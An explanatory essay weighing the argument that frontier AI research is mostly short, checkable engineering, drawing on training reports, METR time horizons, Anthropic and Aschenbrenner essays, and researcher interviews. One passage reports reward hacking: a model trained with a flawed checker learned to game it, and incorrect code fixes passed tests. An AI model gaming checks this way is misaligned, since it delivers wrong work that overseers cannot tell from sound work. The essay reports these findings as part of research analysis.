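# The argument that frontier AI research is mostly short, checkable engineering work

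## How frontier models are built, and what the argument claims

Frontier AI research means designing, training and improving the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Some staff at AI laboratories, and some forecasters, argue that this work consists mostly of short engineering jobs with results that anyone can check quickly, such as fixing a bug, or changing a setting and running a test to see if it helps. If they are right, AI systems that already do well on coding tests may have most of the skill that AI research needs, and could take over much of the work of building their successors.

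### From an idea to a finished model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pre-training, which takes most of the computing power, the model reads text in small pieces called tokens and predicts each next one. A formula turns its errors into a single number, the loss, and the training program adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss, repeating this hundreds of thousands of times. Mid-training continues the process on better-chosen data and longer documents. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and solve tasks, partly by having it imitate good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

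The leading companies keep much of their method secret, so the fullest accounts come from teams that publish theirs. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company, a hub for open AI software, trained SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. The order of work seems much the same at the leading companies, though neither project documents one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs, and add the successful ideas to a core training run.

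Take one invented change and follow it through. The learning rate sets how far each nudge moves the parameters. If it is too high, training blows up; if it is too low, training crawls. Teams therefore vary it over a run according to a schedule. For a long time the usual choice was cosine decay, in which the rate rises briefly and then falls along a smooth curve that has to end exactly when training ends. Suppose a researcher proposes to hold the rate at its peak throughout pre-training and let it fall only afterwards, so that the team can prolong the run if it finds more computing time. (The researcher is imaginary. The K2 Team did train five of its six models roughly this way, and the durations below come from real projects.)

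Coming up with the idea takes minutes. Implementing it takes little longer, because the schedule in Hugging Face's setup is only a few lines of a configuration file. A brief trial run will show whether the code works, but nothing at this point shows whether the idea deserves a proper test.

The next step is a small-scale experiment, called an ablation. Hugging Face's standard version trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took about a day and a half on eight GPUs, the processors used for training. The team changed one thing at a time and compared the loss and benchmark scores with those of an unchanged model. One test compared cosine decay with a schedule that holds the learning rate steady and then lowers it over the last 10 or 20% of training. Cosine decay was ahead until the drop began, but the other schedule then caught up, and the final scores were similar. Anyone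 who had stopped the test before the drop would have rejected a sound schedule on the basis of clear but misleading results.

A larger test follows. For SmolLM3 this meant the full 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, under 1% of the eventual 11 trillion. In Hugging Face's experience a change that hurts at small scale can safely be dropped, while one that helps may not carry over. Learning rates are especially awkward, because the best value depends on the size of the model and the length of the run. The K2 Team tried many rates on small models and found that the best one fell roughly with the inverse square root of the parameter count N:

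η_best ∝ N^(−1/2)

A model four times as large therefore needs about half the learning rate, and the team could use this rule to choose a rate for its largest model without running full-size trials. Other small tests had less clear results. When the same team halved the batch size (the amount of text the model processes between updates to its weights), the final training loss improved by 2.7 to 5.1% across the three model sizes tested. On validation text, the loss improved by about 1% or less at two sizes and got slightly worse at the third. The team chose the smaller batch.

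Then the change goes into the main run, which for SmolLM3 took 30 days on 384 GPUs. Repeating a run of that size with the old schedule just to compare would take too much compute, so the change can't be checked directly at the scale that matters most. Side effects can also appear in the main run. In an earlier K2 model with cosine decay, the vast majority of loss spikes (sudden jumps in the loss) came in the first 40% of training. In later runs with a constant peak learning rate, only 43 to 67% of them did. The team's hypothesis is that the constant rate caused the difference.

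Post-training can again change which option looks best. Hugging Face's first fine-tuning trials took 30 to 90 minutes on eight GPUs, while the K2 Team needed 13.3 days to post-train its largest model. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) judges learning rate schedules by how well models perform after supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers, and finds that models pre-trained without decay do better. A team that picks the best pre-trained model and only then looks for the best way to fine-tune it can miss a better combination of the two.

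Developers evaluate models throughout this process, and benchmarks usually produce scores quickly but can miss problems. An early post-trained version of SmolLM3 had acceptable scores but ignored requests to play a character such as a pirate. Hugging Face staff discovered by chatting with their models that a bug in their data processing had deleted every system message, the text that sets a model's role, from the training data.

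Debugging and infrastructure take effort at every stage. Hugging Face ran over 100 ablations for SmolLM3, and the ablations and debugging together used 161,280 GPU-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run. One fault in the program that feeds data to the model slowed training more as the planned number of steps grew, so it was barely noticeable in the short ablations.

### Short, checkable, engineering

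Under this argument, most frontier AI research tasks have three properties. A task is short if it takes a skilled person minutes to about a day. It is checkable if a test or a score can show, quickly and with few resources, whether the result is right, wrong or better than before. It is engineering if it consists of writing code, building infrastructure, or running and debugging experiments towards a goal that somebody has already set.

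The three properties matter to the argument for different reasons. Short tasks are feasible for AI systems that fail at long ones. If a task is checkable, a system can try it repeatedly and keep the best attempt, and developers can train the system on such tasks by reinforcement learning. Coding test results are strong evidence of how well AI systems can do the work only if the work is engineering. The argument may therefore fail for a task that has only two of the properties.

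Some engineering work, such as recovering from training crashes, is not short. Near step 199,555 of pre-training, the loss of the K2 Team's largest model jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The software reloaded a saved copy of the model from step 199,500 and tried again. Of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked there. Rewinding to step 196,000 got training past that point, but new spikes appeared soon after. The run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rewind to step 200,000 carried it through. Each attempt clearly passed or failed, but the engineers had no quick way to find the cause and had to judge how far back to go.

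Checks can also miss a bug. SmolLM3 did not fit in one GPU's memory, so the software split it across two and mistakenly gave both halves the same random seed. The loss fell smoothly, and it took about a trillion tokens for benchmark scores to show that the 3-billion-parameter model was doing worse than its 1.7-billion-parameter predecessor had at the same stage. The Hugging Face team then found and fixed the fault within a day, with a couple of lines of code, and restarted the run. This was a short, checkable job only if timed from the discovery of the problem rather than from the original mistake.

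Choosing what to test is much harder to check. A researcher can decide in a ten-minute conversation to use the week's computing time on learning-rate schedules and leave the data mixture alone. The experiment will show whether the new schedule works, but not what the other experiment would have found, so nobody can tell whether the choice was right. Researchers call the skill involved "research taste", which means knowing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust.

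One reply is that taste matters less when experiments need little time and computing power, because a team can try everything. Hugging Face partly supports this with examples of sensible intuitions that tests overturned. But its staff also warn that a model's components interact and that no team has the time or computing power to try every combination. Some parts of taste may be checkable. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts. The experiment tested the choice between two given ideas, which is a much narrower skill than coming up with them.

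The length of a task also depends on whether it includes the time an experiment takes to run. The day-and-a-half ablation might need an hour of a researcher's time for setting up and reading graphs. An AI system that did this work instantly would still wait a day and a half for the result.

### What "mostly" might mean

"Mostly" could refer to working hours, the number of steps, or the resulting progress, and short tasks can easily make up a different share of each. Suppose a team makes 100 changes to its model in a year. Ninety take a day each and ten take twenty days each. Short tasks then make up 90% of the steps but only 90 of the 290 working days, or 31%. If one of the ten long projects produced half of the year's improvement, the short tasks produced at most the other half, and perhaps much less. Alternatively, the long projects might all fail, and the year's improvement would come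 from the small fixes.

So even a complete log of tasks can't show how the hours were spent, and a survey of those hours still wouldn't show which work produced the improvement. OpenAI likewise acknowledges that the amount of code its researchers produce is easy to count but hard to interpret, because its relationship to research progress is uncertain.

The reading based on progress matters most for the argument and is the hardest to measure. Crediting a step with a share of the improvement requires knowing how good the model would have been without it, and nobody finds this out for changes in a main training run. Even if they did, the credit might not divide neatly among the steps. OpenAI writes that capabilities advance when all the steps go right together, and that a failure at any of them can hold back the whole loop. If a run would crash without a certain bug fix, the fix could get credit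 for all of the run's improvement or very little of it, depending on the counting method.

The time researchers spend on tasks that AI can't do limits how much AI can speed up their work. If short engineering tasks fill 80% of researchers' time and AI systems come to do all of them instantly, the remaining 20% still takes as long as before. The work then goes at most five times as fast, even if computing power never runs short. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort.

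### How tests measure AI systems on such work

Most of the evidence comes from agents, which are AI models that run code and use tools over many steps to finish a task. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. One of the best known is from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. In January METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

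METR summarises the results as a time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and their typical successful time becomes the length of the task. Each agent then tries every task six times. Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a falling curve to the results. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the form

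p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the length at which that chance is 50%, and β describes how steeply the curve falls. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes 80%, which works out as h divided by 4^(1/β). It is always shorter than the 50% horizon, because an agent can only be that reliable on easier tasks. With β equal to 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour.

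The size of the gap depends partly on the choice of curve. METR (2026) reported in March that its curve is very sensitive to results on very easy tasks, which tends to push the 80% figure down and the 50% figure up. For recent models, other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The underlying uncertainty is even larger. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. METR considers its current tasks unable to give reliable figures above 16 hours.

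A four-hour horizon refers to the human labour that an agent replaces, not to how long the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. METR also compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project, since every task comes with complete instructions and most research work does not. Because the tasks are self-contained and designed for a program to score, good results on them can't show how much of research is like that. Chan and colleagues make a related complaint that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and have little on generating research ideas or choosing among them.

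Under METR's definition of a single task, a thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones, counts as one long task. An agent with a modest time horizon could do a great deal of frontier research if that research resembles the maths problems, but if it resembles the debugging, the number of small steps is a poor guide to the horizon an agent would need.

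### Four questions for any piece of evidence

1. How short were the tasks? The answer should separate the hours of a skilled person from the time spent waiting for a machine.
2. How checkable were they? It matters who or what did the checking, how long the answer took to arrive, and whether a high score could hide a bad result.
3. What share of research do they represent, and is that a share of hours, of steps or of progress?
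4. Did success transfer? A gain on a small model may vanish on a large one, and an agent that does well on scored tasks may do badly where nobody has written a scoring rule.

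## The argument as Jack Clark and Anthropic state it

Two essays from 2026 set out the argument most fully. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published *Automating AI Research* in his newsletter, *Import AI*, in May. Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which Clark wrote with his colleague Marina Favaro, in June. The essays share much of their reasoning, several examples and a line from Thomas Edison, so one does not independently confirm the other. Anthropic also sells the models whose abilities both essays describe.

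### Aschenbrenner's version

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made an earlier version of the argument in his essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he calls the job of an AI researcher "fairly straightforward". In his account, researchers read the literature, think of new questions, run experiments to test their ideas, interpret the results and start again. They do all of this on a computer, so automating the job requires no robots. Aschenbrenner thought AI systems could match or surpass the best human researchers by the end of 2027 if trends simply continued.

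Aschenbrenner stresses how simple some of the field's biggest advances were. One example is normalization, which rescales the numbers passing through a network to keep them in a manageable range. Another is the residual connection, which adds a layer's input back to its output, so the layer computes f(x) + x instead of f(x). His last example is a correction to a rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues published the rule in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it in 2022 with the "Chinchilla" scaling law. Aschenbrenner describes the correction as fixing a bug.

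These examples show that an important change can take very little code. They are weaker evidence about how hard such changes are to find, since few of the countless possible one-line changes to a network help. The faulty scaling rule stood for two years before anyone published the correction. On a smaller scale, SmolLM3's duplicated random seed was quick to fix only once somebody knew there was a fault. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, objects more broadly that AI research requires reasoning about situations that no training dataset covers.

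Aschenbrenner himself considers computing power the most important bottleneck, because millions of automated researchers would have no more of it for experiments than human researchers do. He credits the best form of this objection to a friend, James Bradbury, who points out that tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning but contribute little to progress at the leading laboratories. Bradbury thinks this is because they lack computing power.

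Aschenbrenner replies that automated researchers would get at least ten times as much out of the same computing power. Colleagues at AI laboratories agreed with him that most projects could save a factor of 3 to 10 by avoiding silly bugs, getting things right on the first try and running only the most informative experiments. Recognising those experiments in advance takes research taste, not just the engineering skill needed to avoid bugs. He also describes a senior researcher who kept telling an intern that the experiments the intern suggested were unnecessary, because the researcher could already predict the results. His version of the argument therefore depends on AI systems having excellent taste, which he expects them to gain by reading the whole literature and training on the outcomes of millions of experiments. He concedes that the last 10% of the job may be especially hard to automate,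 but guesses that this would cause a delay of only a couple of years.

### From the scaling loop to automated research

Clark and Anthropic assume less, because they do not require AI systems to have good ideas. Their reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. AI advances mainly through a loop. Developers take a system that works well, scale up some part of it, see what breaks, fix that and scale up again.
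2. Ideas that change the whole approach arrive years apart. Both essays give the same two examples: the transformer, which is the network design behind today's language models, and mixture-of-experts, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network.
3. Many of a researcher's tasks would take a person a few hours. Clark mentions cleaning data, reading data and launching experiments.
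4. AI models can now complete tasks of that length, and can string many of them together.
5. Even uncreative AI systems can therefore push AI forward, although more slowly than systems with original ideas could.

The loop suits an uncreative system because each failure shows what to fix next. If a training run crashes, the next job is obviously to stop it crashing. Other faults are less obvious, such as SmolLM3's missing system messages, which its benchmark scores did not reveal.

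Clark thinks AI systems can also take over deciding which part to scale up, since much research consists of rerunning existing experiments with different settings. As an early example, he cites neural architecture search, in which a program automatically looks for good network designs. Frontier training runs are too expensive for this kind of search, though, and Clark grants that intuition helps in picking the settings most worth varying.

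Clark supports the claim about task length mainly with METR's 50% time horizon, which by his figures rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. He also cites several benchmarks, including SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, and CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing a published paper's results from its code and data. The best score on CORE-Bench's hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On MLE-Bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, the best score rose from 16.9% to 64.4% in sixteen months.

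Clark acknowledges that every benchmark has flaws and asks readers to look at the trend across all of them. That is a reasonable answer to flaws that differ between tests. It doesn't address the limitation the benchmarks share with METR's tasks, which is that somebody has already chosen each task and written a way to score it.

Clark also reads the time horizon generously. He writes that people can trust AI systems to work independently on tasks that would take a person tens of hours, but the figure he cites is 12 hours at a 50% success rate. Models succeed more often on shorter tasks. On METR's curve, with the steepness parameter β set to 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time, which is a fair starting figure for tasks of a few hours if real research tasks resemble METR's.

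Anthropic also argues that large-scale research progress depends mostly on the tools and resources that determine how many experiments a team can run and how quickly it gets results. This supports the view that genius matters little, but it also weakens the case for rapid acceleration. If the number of experiments limits progress, a laboratory that automates its engineers without adding GPUs can't run many more experiments. It would gain mainly by wasting fewer of them, as Aschenbrenner argued.

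### Concessions about taste and new ideas

Clark wrote in May that AI could not yet invent radically new ideas. He believes AI can already automate vast areas of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but says it is not yet clear how much of AI research it can automate. The early signs of creativity he had found came mostly from mathematics and computer science. In one project, mathematicians had a Gemini model attempt about 700 problems associated with Paul Erdős. They got 13 solutions and considered one of them interesting. Clark warns that the two fields may be unusually suited to AI. One likely reason is that mathematicians can check a proof line by line, which nobody can do with a research agenda.

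Anthropic divides the building of a frontier model into engineering and research, where research means deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. It reports from internal data that Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but still falls well short at choosing goals. Anthropic itself raises the objection that choosing problems may be the part that matters most, and says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and architectures could produce that kind of judgement.

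Anthropic gives two responses. In the cautious one, it assumes that Claude never develops good taste. People would then spend most of their time setting directions, which Anthropic estimates is a single-digit percentage of the work, and each would steer far more projects than before. This would speed up progress much only if the supply of good directions kept pace with the supply of labour, and it might not, because a person steering twenty projects has less time to think about each than a person steering two. Taste may also depend on practice at the work Claude would take over, since the senior researcher in Aschenbrenner's story had built up those intuitions through years of experimenting with models.

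The bolder response is that research taste may be one more ability that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. Those precedents offer some support, but the earlier skills were easier to learn from feedback, because a reader can tell at once whether an explanation of a joke is right, while a research direction may take months to produce results. Anthropic describes a future in which scaling cannot produce judgement and progress stalls until somebody has a new idea, but it considers this unlikely.

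Clark puts the chance that an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement at 60% or more by the end of 2028, and at 30% for 2027. He expects a demonstration with a smaller model, well behind the frontier, within a year or two. He expects full automation in 2028 rather than 2027 because he thinks AI research requires some creativity and unorthodox insight, which AI systems had not yet shown in a major way.

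That reason seems to conflict with the claim that uncreative systems can advance AI by themselves. The two are consistent if such systems can keep improving existing models but can't replace human researchers altogether. The argument about short engineering tasks then supports a forecast of faster research, while the forecast of research without people depends on a separate assumption that AI systems will become creative in time. Clark seems to accept something like this. He writes that if full automation has not happened by the end of 2028, that will have revealed a fundamental deficiency in the current approach, and progress will need human invention.

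### Why so much depends on checking

An AI system that usually succeeds at each of the many tasks in a research project may still fail at the project as a whole. Clark does a calculation of this kind about safety. He imagines an alignment technique (a method for keeping an AI system's behaviour in line with human intentions) that is 99.9% accurate. Its accuracy falls to about 95% over 50 generations of AI systems building their successors, and to about 61% over 500 generations. He doesn't apply the same arithmetic to the research itself.

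Suppose a project has twenty steps, each of which would take a person three hours. An AI system gets each step right 80% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the project. The chance that all twenty steps succeed is

0.8^20 ≈ 1.2%

A system that does well on single tasks would almost never complete this 60-hour project.

Now add a perfect check after every step and allow the system three tries. A step fails only if all three tries fail, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. The chance of completing the project becomes

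(1 − 0.2^3)^20 = 0.992^20 ≈ 85%

The system is no more skilled than before, and succeeds more often only because it can recognise a failure and try again. With unlimited tries, the chance of success approaches 100%, even for a system that gets each step right only one time in ten. Claims that fairly unreliable AI systems could do most of AI research therefore depend heavily on the quality of the checks.

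Real checks make mistakes. Suppose this one passes every correct result but also passes one wrong result in ten, and the system retries each step until something passes. On any given try, the system produces a correct result 80% of the time. It produces a wrong result that passes 2% of the time, and one that fails the check the remaining 18%. Retrying eliminates the 18% but can't separate the correct results from the wrong ones that passed. The share of accepted results that are correct is therefore

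0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 97.6%

and the chance that all twenty are correct is about 61%. More computing power does not raise this figure. The system will also report all twenty steps as complete in every case, so its users can't tell the sound projects from the others.

With unlimited retries the result is very sensitive to the quality of the check, and more so when the steps are hard:

| Wrong results that pass the check | All 20 steps correct, at 80% success per try | All 20 steps correct, at 50% success per try |
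|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 82% |
| 1 in 10 | 61% | 15% |
| 1 in 3 | 20% | 0.3% |

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, demonstrated this ceiling on programming problems. They took solutions that had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests and ran a much larger set of hidden tests on them. The weaker models' solutions failed these more often than the stronger models' did. Some weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. Those models are now old, but the ceiling applies to any system whose checks sometimes pass wrong answers. Stroebl and colleagues contrast such checks with mathematical proof checkers, which they treat as never accepting a false proof.

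Whether one in ten is a realistic error rate depends on the check. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic checks in AI training and finds a wide range. On one set of maths problems, a rule-based checker passed no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of the right ones, while an AI model judging answers to the same problems passed 33.6% of the wrong ones. For 28.5% of the SWE-bench coding tasks sampled, an automated attacker found a known-incorrect fix that passed the tests. An AI system that keeps revising its work until the tests pass could also end up with an incorrect fix, even if it isn't trying to cheat.

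All these figures assume that errors are independent, so that failing a step once doesn't make a second failure more likely. In practice, a system that misunderstands a step may fail it every time. Suppose each step has a 10% chance of being beyond the system, which handles the others well enough to average 80% overall. Then even with a perfect check and unlimited retries, it would complete the project only 0.9^20 ≈ 12% of the time. Dependence between different steps, however, raises the success rate. If all the failures fell in the same fifth of projects, 80% of projects would succeed with no check. METR's curve, with the same settings as before, gives about 17% for a single 60-hour task, well above the 1.2% expected if errors were independent. The curve is unreliable at that length, but agents on long tasks do get chances to notice and repair their mistakes.

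A check's errors may also be correlated. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading AI models acting as judges provided about as much information as two independent ones, so adding judges helps less than one might hope. Checks can also get worse as the systems they check improve. One checker working without a reference answer caught 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one.

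A model trained on a faulty check can also learn to exploit the fault. In one experiment on arithmetic problems, researchers made a checker approve wrong answers that contained the word "python". The model trained with it ended up with a real accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. Random errors in the check did much less damage and mostly slowed learning. So how much developers gain from checkable tasks depends on the kind of mistakes the check makes as well as the number.

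Some research tasks are much easier to check than others. Clark notes that kernel design is unusually suited to automation because success is easy to verify. Kernels are small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a GPU, and a developer can compare a new kernel's output and speed with the old one's. A small-scale ablation is a weaker check, and for a choice of research direction there is hardly any check to guide another attempt.

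### Whether progress has been incremental

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace which inventions made pre-training more efficient between 2012 and 2023, measured by the reduction in computing power needed to reach the same loss. On small models, most of the changes they tested reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two each, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten. Extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023, the gains they could account for totaled a factor of 3,360. The switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network, contributed a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla correction another 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply together, these two make up 88% of the total and the transformer alone 72%. By this measure, big ideas were as rare as Clark and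 Anthropic say but accounted for most of the progress. The evidence has serious limits. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters, the historical record stops in 2023, and the study leaves out post-training and ran no experiments on training data. It also doesn't count the contribution of scaling itself, although it cites an earlier estimate that computing power grew by about seven orders of magnitude while efficiency grew by about four. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that scaling up may itself have led developers to algorithms that work well at large scale. The scaling loop would then be partly responsible for the big ideas too.

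### Rival expert views

Experts who accept that AI is taking over the engineering still disagree about the consequences. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society to discuss the automation of AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report on that discussion, distinguishes the tasks of research engineers, such as writing code, monitoring experiments and fixing bugs, from those of research scientists, such as forming hypotheses, interpreting unexpected results and allocating computing power. AI systems appeared to help most with engineering, especially coding. One successful researcher said that on well-chosen tasks, AI systems could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours.

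The report describes four ways in which automation might proceed:

- **Explosion.** AI systems do a growing share of the research, each improvement helps produce the next, and any bottleneck soon gives way. A productivity gain of 20% grows to tenfold and eventually a thousandfold.
- **Fizzle.** AI systems take over a growing share of the work here too, but the research yields too little improvement to keep the process going, and capabilities level off early.
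- **Amdahl's law.** AI systems write the code and run the experiments, while tasks they can't do, such as devising whole new research programmes, limit the overall pace.
- **Expanding pie.** Progress may be very fast, but it keeps requiring new kinds of contribution that only people can make.

Clark's forecast of AI research without human involvement needs something like the explosion, at least in its early stages. Anthropic's cautious response, in which people keep setting the directions, is closer to the Amdahl's law or expanding-pie version. The fizzle is a problem for both essays, because it could happen even if every research task were short, checkable and fully automated. AI systems might run the scaling loop perfectly while each round of fixes brought less improvement than the last.

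Some experts also question whether the tasks that AI systems have automated so far are typical. Toner and colleagues explain that, on this view, these tasks are unusually easy to define, describe and assess, so quick progress on them would only bring researchers sooner to the point where progress stalls. The remaining work would be "messy", meaning that it would have vague specifications, depend on a lot of context, involve other people or changing systems, or lack a clear measure of success. Messy tasks are rare in AI evaluations because clean ones are much easier to score. When their report came out in January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for proposing research ideas or setting a research strategy.

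This dispute is hard to settle with data because each side can explain away evidence against it. At the time of the workshop, AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools that would soon improve. Rapid automation of coding is just as ambiguous, since it could be the start of an explosion in AI progress or only the easy part of AI research.

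The report suggests some evidence worth collecting. If researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI systems can't do, that would favour the expanding pie. It would also help to know how a company divides its computing power between experiments designed mainly by people and those designed mainly by AI systems, because the split would indicate how far the company's leaders trust the AI systems' research taste. Much of this information is confidential, and companies may be reluctant to share it.

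## What AI researchers told interviewers about their work

Companies keep much of this information private, but researchers can describe how they spend their days. Two small interview studies collected such descriptions before AI agents could do much of the work. One covered what takes up researchers' time, and the other covered what would still slow them down if they had almost unlimited help.

### Quick ideas and slow engineering

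*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) reports interviews with eight researchers and engineers, conducted for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Three worked, or had recently worked, at large industry laboratories, two on open-source projects, two as graduate students and one at a start-up. Only four had experience developing leading language models, and one of those specialised in evaluating finished models. The study therefore covers AI research in general better than frontier research.

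Each interview lasted an hour. Owen asked participants to describe a typical day and to say which of their tasks AI might automate within five years. He then showed them two tests for AI agents and asked how much time they would save if an agent could do such tasks. In the first test, the agent had to replace a model's attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others, with a "sparse" version that makes fewer comparisons. It then had to fine-tune the model and measure the results. In the second, it had to fix a bug in how a GPU ran several operations at once.

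Six participants stressed that planning and forming hypotheses are important. One said that a poor choice of topic affects everything that follows. Their descriptions suggest that this work takes little time, although Owen could not estimate how much because it overlaps with reading and designing experiments. All eight described coding and debugging as important and slow. One had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention.

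This supports the claim that engineering takes up most of the hours, but is weaker evidence about how short the tasks are. The month on sparse attention might have been a series of short jobs, one for each variant, or a single long job in which each variant depended on the results of the last. Owen also found that ideas and engineering were hard to separate. A researcher who gets an unexpected result while debugging may form a hypothesis about the cause and design a small experiment to test it.

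Six of the eight predicted that an AI system able to do one or both kinds of task would automate a substantial share of their work, such as half their hours or more. Few figures support that estimate. One participant said that a model able to carry out well-defined experiments would save 60% of their time. Another estimated that debugging took up about 70% of coding time. A third thought automating the first kind of task would save only "hours or days in a multi-month project", and two others broadly agreed. The share may also depend on seniority. Owen's shorter account, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), describes engineering as a core part of everyone's work, but the full report adds that senior participants spent less time on it as they moved into management.

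Participants also doubted that the tests captured the hardest part of debugging. Three pointed out that a bug with an error message may be easier to fix than one that only makes the results worse, as SmolLM3's duplicated random seed did. Another participant asked what to conclude if an agent tries a new architecture and reports that it failed. The idea might be bad, or the agent might have made a mistake, and a laboratory that can't tell which will sometimes abandon a good idea.

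Two participants said researchers may need to know the details of an implementation to understand its results. One of them thought good research on anything new requires writing the code yourself. If that is right, handing over the engineering could make the remaining work slower or worse.

### What has happened to the forecasts

In five-year forecasts running to 2029, two participants expected agents to turn plain-language descriptions into working experiments. Four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected only modest help. One of the pessimists thought AI working alongside a researcher could raise productivity by 20 to 50% at most, and called even that optimistic.

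The cautious forecasts are already out of date. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, and that some research staff delegate all of their coding. Several of the paper's contributors, including Jack Clark, work at AI companies. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent said they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, but it would have to be much lower to fall within the pessimist's limit.

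The participants predicted the order of automation more accurately. All eight expected it to focus on implementation rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results, and the laboratories' accounts of 2026 broadly agree. Debugging is only partly solved. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

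Partway through this change, in August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for a larger study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Seventeen described a path on which AI systems first become good programmers and then researchers. One said that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D", which is close to the simplest form of the argument.

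Fifteen of the 25 researchers distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of the 25 thought that AI could easily produce ideas and that the hard part was telling good ones from bad.

Staff at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers had watched the progress first-hand, but they also had commercial reasons for optimism, and people who believe in rapid progress may be more likely to join such companies. The sample may also overrepresent people with that belief, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part and the interviewers found some of them through their papers on AI self-improvement.

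### From hours saved to overall speed

Amdahl's law is usually used to estimate how much faster research would go if AI did half of a researcher's work. The computer architect Gene Amdahl put it forward in 1967 to describe how far extra processors can speed up a program. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) gives the standard formula. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same reasoning to people working with AI, treating the novel part of a task like the part of a program that processors can't share.

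Let a project take one unit of time, and let p be the share of the work that AI speeds up by a factor of s. That share now takes p/s, while the rest still takes 1 − p. The overall speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Owen's interviews suggest that p, the share of the work AI can speed up, is about 0.5. If AI makes that half ten times faster, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its former time and goes 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic's remark that setting directions is a single-digit percentage of the work suggests a p of about 0.95. With the same tenfold speedup, the project then takes 0.05 + 0.095 = 0.145 of its former time and goes 6.9 times as fast.

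| Share of work sped up (p) | Overall speed-up if AI does it 2 times as fast | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

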